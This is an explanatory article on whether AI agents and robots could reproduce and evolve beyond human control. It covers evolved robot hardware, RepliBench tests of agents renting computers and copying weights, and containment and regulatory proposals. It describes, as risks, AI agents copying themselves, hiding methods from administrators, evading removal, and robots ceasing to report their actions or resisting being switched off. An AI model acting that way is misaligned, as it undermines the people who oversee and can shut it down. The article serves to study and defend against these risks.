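Boudry and his critics agree that letting AI evolve in an open setting would be dangerous. Stuff reports that Müller and colleagues accept that catastrophe is less likely if people keep the kind of control a breeder has. They don't claim that AI has already escaped such control, and they say in their reply that the self-copying observed so far did not result from evolution. Both sides want to prevent the release of agents that copy themselves. Boudry thinks it plausible that some will eventually get out, by accident or because someone releases them deliberately.

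They also agree that escaped machines would be hard to eliminate, because attempts to remove them would select for those that evade removal. Suppose each clean-up deletes 90% of ordinary copies but only 50% of a variant that hides better. The ratio of the variant to ordinary copies then grows fivefold with each clean-up, so a variant that starts as one copy in 10,000 is in the majority after six.

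Müller and colleagues warn of a new major transition in evolution and a possible collapse of human society, while Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which obedient AI would help people hunt down feral AI. He points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but this offers little reassurance about a competitor that doesn't need people. In Lo and Zhao's model, the machines' need for people prevents them from driving the human population to zero.

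In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) consider the distinction between breeder and open settings useful but too vague for regulators, who need to measure when an AI system's ability to evolve has become great enough to require controls. One possible measure is the share of new copies that no person decided to make. Regulators would also need to know whether those copies meet the conditions for natural selection.

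## Can machines reproduce without people, and can people keep control of it?

Machines can already carry out many steps of reproduction, but they still depend on things people supply. A robot arm in Bristol has assembled robots from evolved designs, using motors and batteries people had made. In tests, AI agents have rented computers and copied model files, but they were much worse at keeping their copies running. People can still stop machines from multiplying by cutting off what they need, though this is easier with robots than with software.

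### Building an evolved robot

In embodied evolution, genomes move between robots whose bodies stay the same. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, run by British and Dutch universities, tried to evolve the bodies as well and to build them without human help. Angus, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Practical hardware for evolvable robots*, describe how their system turns a genome into a robot:

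1. An evolutionary algorithm produces a genome in simulation. The genome encodes a small network that receives the coordinates of each point in a three-dimensional grid. Its outputs determine where to put plastic and where to attach wheels, sensors and joints.
2. A program corrects features that the machinery can't build, such as pieces of plastic that don't touch the rest.
3. A 3D printer makes the plastic skeleton.
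4. A robot arm inserts a "head" containing a computer and a battery, lifts the skeleton off the printer, clips on the other parts and plugs in their cables.
5. The finished robot receives its control program wirelessly.

A new body may need a different way of moving, so the robot also has to learn. *Lamarckian Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots* describes a framework by Ágoston Eiben, one of the project's researchers, that marks three moments in a robot's life: conception, when construction starts; delivery, when construction ends; and fertility, when the robot can first become a parent. The robot trains between delivery and fertility. The algorithm then favours robots that do well at a task when it selects parents for the next generation.

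The printer and the arm could turn a digital design into a working robot by themselves. But people designed and built the parts that the arm clipped on, chose the task and decided how to score it. The team had hoped that the robots might recharge themselves, and chose a type of battery that is safer to charge unattended. This battery supplied so little power that it ruled out many robot bodies.

A leg with two joints shows how. Each cable loses about one volt for every amp it carries, and the electronics may restart if a leg loses more than two volts in total. The first cable carries current for both joints and the second only for the outer one. If the joints draw currents I₁ and I₂, the leg therefore works reliably only when

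I₁ + 2I₂ ≤ 2.

If the inner joint draws 1 amp, the outer one can draw only half an amp. The printer imposed limits too. It builds upwards from a flat plate, so every robot had a flat underside, which is where new shapes would have helped most on rough ground.

These limits also interfered with evolution. When the researchers discarded designs they couldn't build, they cut off many lines of descent, and the population became less varied. Repairing the designs preserved more variety, but a small change in a genome could then have no effect on the body, or a very large one. That weakens the resemblance between parents and offspring that selection depends on. Many of the evolved robots were flat rings. One had a wedge-shaped body that slid around the corners of obstacles without sensing them, but useful novelties like this were rare. Angus and colleagues present the project as a source of lessons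 and don't recommend copying the system.

Eiben, Ellers and colleagues noted in *Robot Evolution* (2021) that no 3D printer could produce a working robot complete with processor, battery, sensors and motors, though they expected this to change. The robots in *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026) were still made of printed plastic and ready-made motors. They had evolved in simulation for tasks such as turning objects and hanging from a bar, and the researchers built only the winning designs.

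### Machines that grow from other machines

Robots could avoid some manufacturing by reusing parts. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, built robots from motorised bars that extend from 28 to 43 centimetres and have a magnet at each end. They count a robot's growth as metabolism only if it grows on its own or with help from robots made of the same parts, and people supply nothing except energy and more parts.

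A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six bars joined into a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then combined into a larger flat shape. This shape crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it at least 66.5% faster on a gentle slope. In another experiment, a robot dropped a bar that had lost power and replaced it with one it had found. A tetrahedron also helped other bars form a new tetrahedron by lifting them through a slot, which worked in three of the last ten attempts.

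A person controlled the bars from a keyboard throughout. To see what would happen without an operator, Wyder and colleagues gave simulated bars random commands in 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each. The flat six-bar shape formed in 44.3% of the runs, but the tetrahedron never formed. The researchers argue that it would have formed eventually, since an operator had made one, and that the bars could therefore grow by acting at random. That may be true, but with no tetrahedron in 2,000 runs, the chance is probably below about 0.15% per run, and the researchers had already adjusted the ledge and the obstacle beside it to make folding easier.

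These robots could grow and repair themselves, but they had no genomes. The new tetrahedron inherited nothing from the one that lifted it, and the operator's commands determined its shape. Each part cost more than $200 in materials alone, and the robots could neither make parts nor generate electricity.

A population of robots that depends on supplied parts can grow only as fast as the supply allows. If every robot could build another each week, ten robots would become 10,240 in ten weeks. But if each new robot needs four motors, and a factory delivers 100 motors a week, there can be at most 260 robots by then, however good they are at building. To escape this limit, the robots would have to make motors, batteries and processors themselves, which would require mines, chip factories and power stations.

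A limit on the number of robots wouldn't stop selection, however. Signalling evolved in NoiseWorld even though its population never grew. If motors were scarce, selection would favour robots that are good at getting them, perhaps by taking them from other robots.

### What software needs to copy itself

Copying a program is quick and doesn't require a printer. But a large AI model runs only on powerful computers, so an agent that copied itself would also have to obtain computers, pay for them and keep running on them. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* divides the problem into four abilities and tests each separately, using simulated versions of outside services where possible.

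| Ability | Example of a task | What the first models tested could do |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain money and computers | Open an account with a cloud provider | Rent computers and handle cryptocurrency, but not pass an identity check with faked photographs |
| Obtain the model's weights | Copy the weights to another server | Get past simple security, but not more realistic defences |
| Start copies on other computers | Set up a copy that can itself set up another | Succeed at parts of the work |
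| Keep the copies running | Build a system to control a network of machines | Succeed at parts of the work, but not set up agents that run reliably |

In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. When the researchers used only the hardest versions of the tasks, it met that standard in nine groups. A model can meet it by succeeding on only 7% of attempts, which gives a 52% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰). One success may be enough for an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but an agent that loses its access after the first failure needs to be much more reliable.

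The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the British government released in December 2025, gives later figures. On 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still better at getting money and computers than at starting copies and keeping them running.

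The institute warns that these are simplified tasks, and that a model would have to complete several in a row without being caught to copy itself in the real world. If each of four stages had a 60% chance of success, an agent would get through all of them 13% of the time (0.6⁴). With ten independent attempts, though, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 75%. Detection therefore matters at least as much as the success rate. Some agents could also skip the stage of stealing a model's weights, since anyone can download those of an open model.

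The scores are also more than a year old. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke into another company's systems, so current models would probably score higher on some of the tasks.

Müller and colleagues cite papers from 2025 and 2026 reporting that AI systems copied themselves in test environments, sometimes without being explicitly asked to. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence yet of models trying to do this spontaneously. Whether the two accounts conflict depends on what counts as spontaneous, because a model that isn't explicitly asked to copy itself may still have a task and tools that make copying an obvious step.

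### Copying is not enough for evolution

Selection can only act on copies that differ from one another. Eiben and colleagues describe a machine from 2005, made of identical cubes, that could build a replica of itself. They don't count this as evolution because the replicas were exact and the machine had no genome that could vary.

Whether copies of an AI agent could evolve depends partly on what the agent copies. For example, an agent might discover a better way to hide from administrators and write it in its notes. New copies can use the method if the agent copies its notes along with its program, but they have to rediscover it if the agent copies only the original program. Useful changes would probably come from such discoveries more often than from copying errors.

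Copies also have to last long enough to make more copies. If 1,000 agents each leave 0.8 copies on average before someone shuts them down, about 107 remain after ten generations. The population will eventually die out, but it will make about 4,000 copies in total before then. If one copy in 10,000 has a change that lets it leave more than one successor, there is a 33% chance that at least one such copy appears. Many of these would still die out by bad luck. A quick shutdown therefore limits the immediate damage and also leaves fewer chances for such a change to occur.

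### Keeping reproduction in one place

Eiben and colleagues argue that people should decide how to control evolving robots before the technology works. They worry that robots could multiply until they use up local resources, or evolve harmful ways of doing their jobs, such as cutting up car tyres to get rubber. They add that large numbers of simple robots working together could do a lot of harm without human-level intelligence. Their main proposal is to allow robots to reproduce only in one or a few centres. Staff there could limit how many robots are made each day, inspect each genome before building the robot, test every new robot before releasing it, and shut down all reproduction with a single switch.

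They also suggest giving robots values that stop them from wanting to reproduce elsewhere, but warn that these values could change as the robots evolve. The centre would have to check that every new generation still has them.

A centre of this kind would keep the robots in a breeder setting, but Eiben and colleagues see three ways robots could evolve to escape it. The least likely is finding another way to reproduce, which people could prevent by controlling the supply of some essential ingredient. More realistically, robots might stop reporting what they do, so the researchers recommend a compulsory recorder like those in aircraft. Robots might also evolve big eyes or endearing movements that make people reluctant to switch them off. These traits could spread without any robot intending it, because robots that people spared would leave more offspring.

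The centre would control the production of bodies but not necessarily the evolution of behaviour. Robots that had already left it could still exchange and replace their control programs, as they do in embodied evolution. To prevent this, people would have to either block these exchanges or inspect the programs regularly.

Müller and colleagues want similar control over software. They recommend keeping the reproduction of AI systems under "absolute and complete" central human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. They argue that machines that copy themselves efficiently would eventually divert resources that people need. Like Eiben and colleagues, they don't think this requires great intelligence, and they point out that the rabies virus manipulates mammals far more complex than itself.

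Complete control is much harder with software than with robots. A robot centre has a door, a printer and a store of parts that people can control. A model whose weights are public may already be on thousands of computers, and its developer can't recall or repair those copies. The AI Security Institute says people can also cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals. In late 2025, it estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Rules for the leading companies could therefore delay the spread of an ability by some months, but wouldn't prevent it for long unless they also covered open models.

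People have more control over the large computers that run these models. Cloud companies could check who is renting them and shut down machines that no person has agreed to pay for. This would be the software equivalent of controlling the supply of motors, but it wouldn't stop an agent that broke into other people's computers.

### Assessing whether a system can evolve

Even a system that can't copy itself today may acquire the ability when someone gives it new tools. Rana and Singh therefore propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers an agent's tools, memory and surroundings as well as its model. It would look for five properties:

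- The system can create new copies or instances of itself.
- Changes to its instructions, memory, tools or code persist and can be inherited.
- It has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting its code, retraining its model or merging it with another.
- Something makes some variants more successful than others, such as test scores, sales or an ability to avoid removal.
- It can act outside its own program, for example through a web browser, a cloud account or a robot.

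The first four are close to the conditions for natural selection, and the fifth concerns how far the results could spread. Rana and Singh would also require developers of powerful agents to record where each version of an agent's instructions, memory and tools came from. Before release, they would have to show that agents can't obtain cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would need a digital signature that developers could revoke, and agents would have to pass shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions.

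These rules would make it easier to notice when an agent had begun to form a line of descent. But the five properties alone don't separate breeder settings from open ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine has at least the first four, yet people still control its copying. An assessor would also need to ask who can stop the copying and how quickly.

Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of their proposals are yes-or-no rules. Such rules are easy to audit in companies that cooperate. They offer less protection against agents that have already escaped, because a stolen computer can still run a program whose signature has expired.

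### Does containment breed resistance?

In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues compare escaped agents that evade removal to bacteria that resist antibiotics.

Consider a million copies of an escaped agent, of which one in 10,000 is resistant. Each round of removal deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 50% of the resistant ones. If no copies reproduce between rounds, the average numbers are:

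| Rounds of removal | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 9,999 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 | 12.5 | 93% |

After three rounds, most of the remaining copies are resistant, because the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies grows fiftyfold each round. But only about 14 of the million copies are left, and a few more rounds would probably remove them all. A population can therefore become almost entirely resistant while people are successfully eliminating it.

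A resistant copy has an even chance of surviving each round of removals, so the resistant population grows only if it more than doubles between rounds. If it triples, each round leaves one and a half times as many copies as the last, and the original 100 exceed a million after 23 rounds. People can respond by removing copies more often, which leaves less time for them to multiply, or by finding a better way to detect resistant ones.

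Boudry's comparison with computer viruses relies on the second response. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, and a new virus often has an advantage at first, but defenders have usually updated their software long before it reaches every computer. This contest has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic result. In the example, suppose the defenders learn to remove 90% of resistant copies after ten rounds of growth, when there are about 5,800 of them. Even if the copies keep tripling between rounds, each round now leaves only 30% as many as the one before, and the average number left falls below one after eight more rounds.

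That calculation assumes that no copy becomes resistant to the new method in the meantime. Boudry accepts that an AI could win permanently if it improved itself faster than anyone could respond, but he finds this very implausible. The history of computer viruses only partly supports that view, because most viruses gain new abilities only when people rewrite them. Defenders have therefore been competing mainly with human programmers, who need time to study each new defence. An agent that could rewrite itself after every failed attempt might need much less time.
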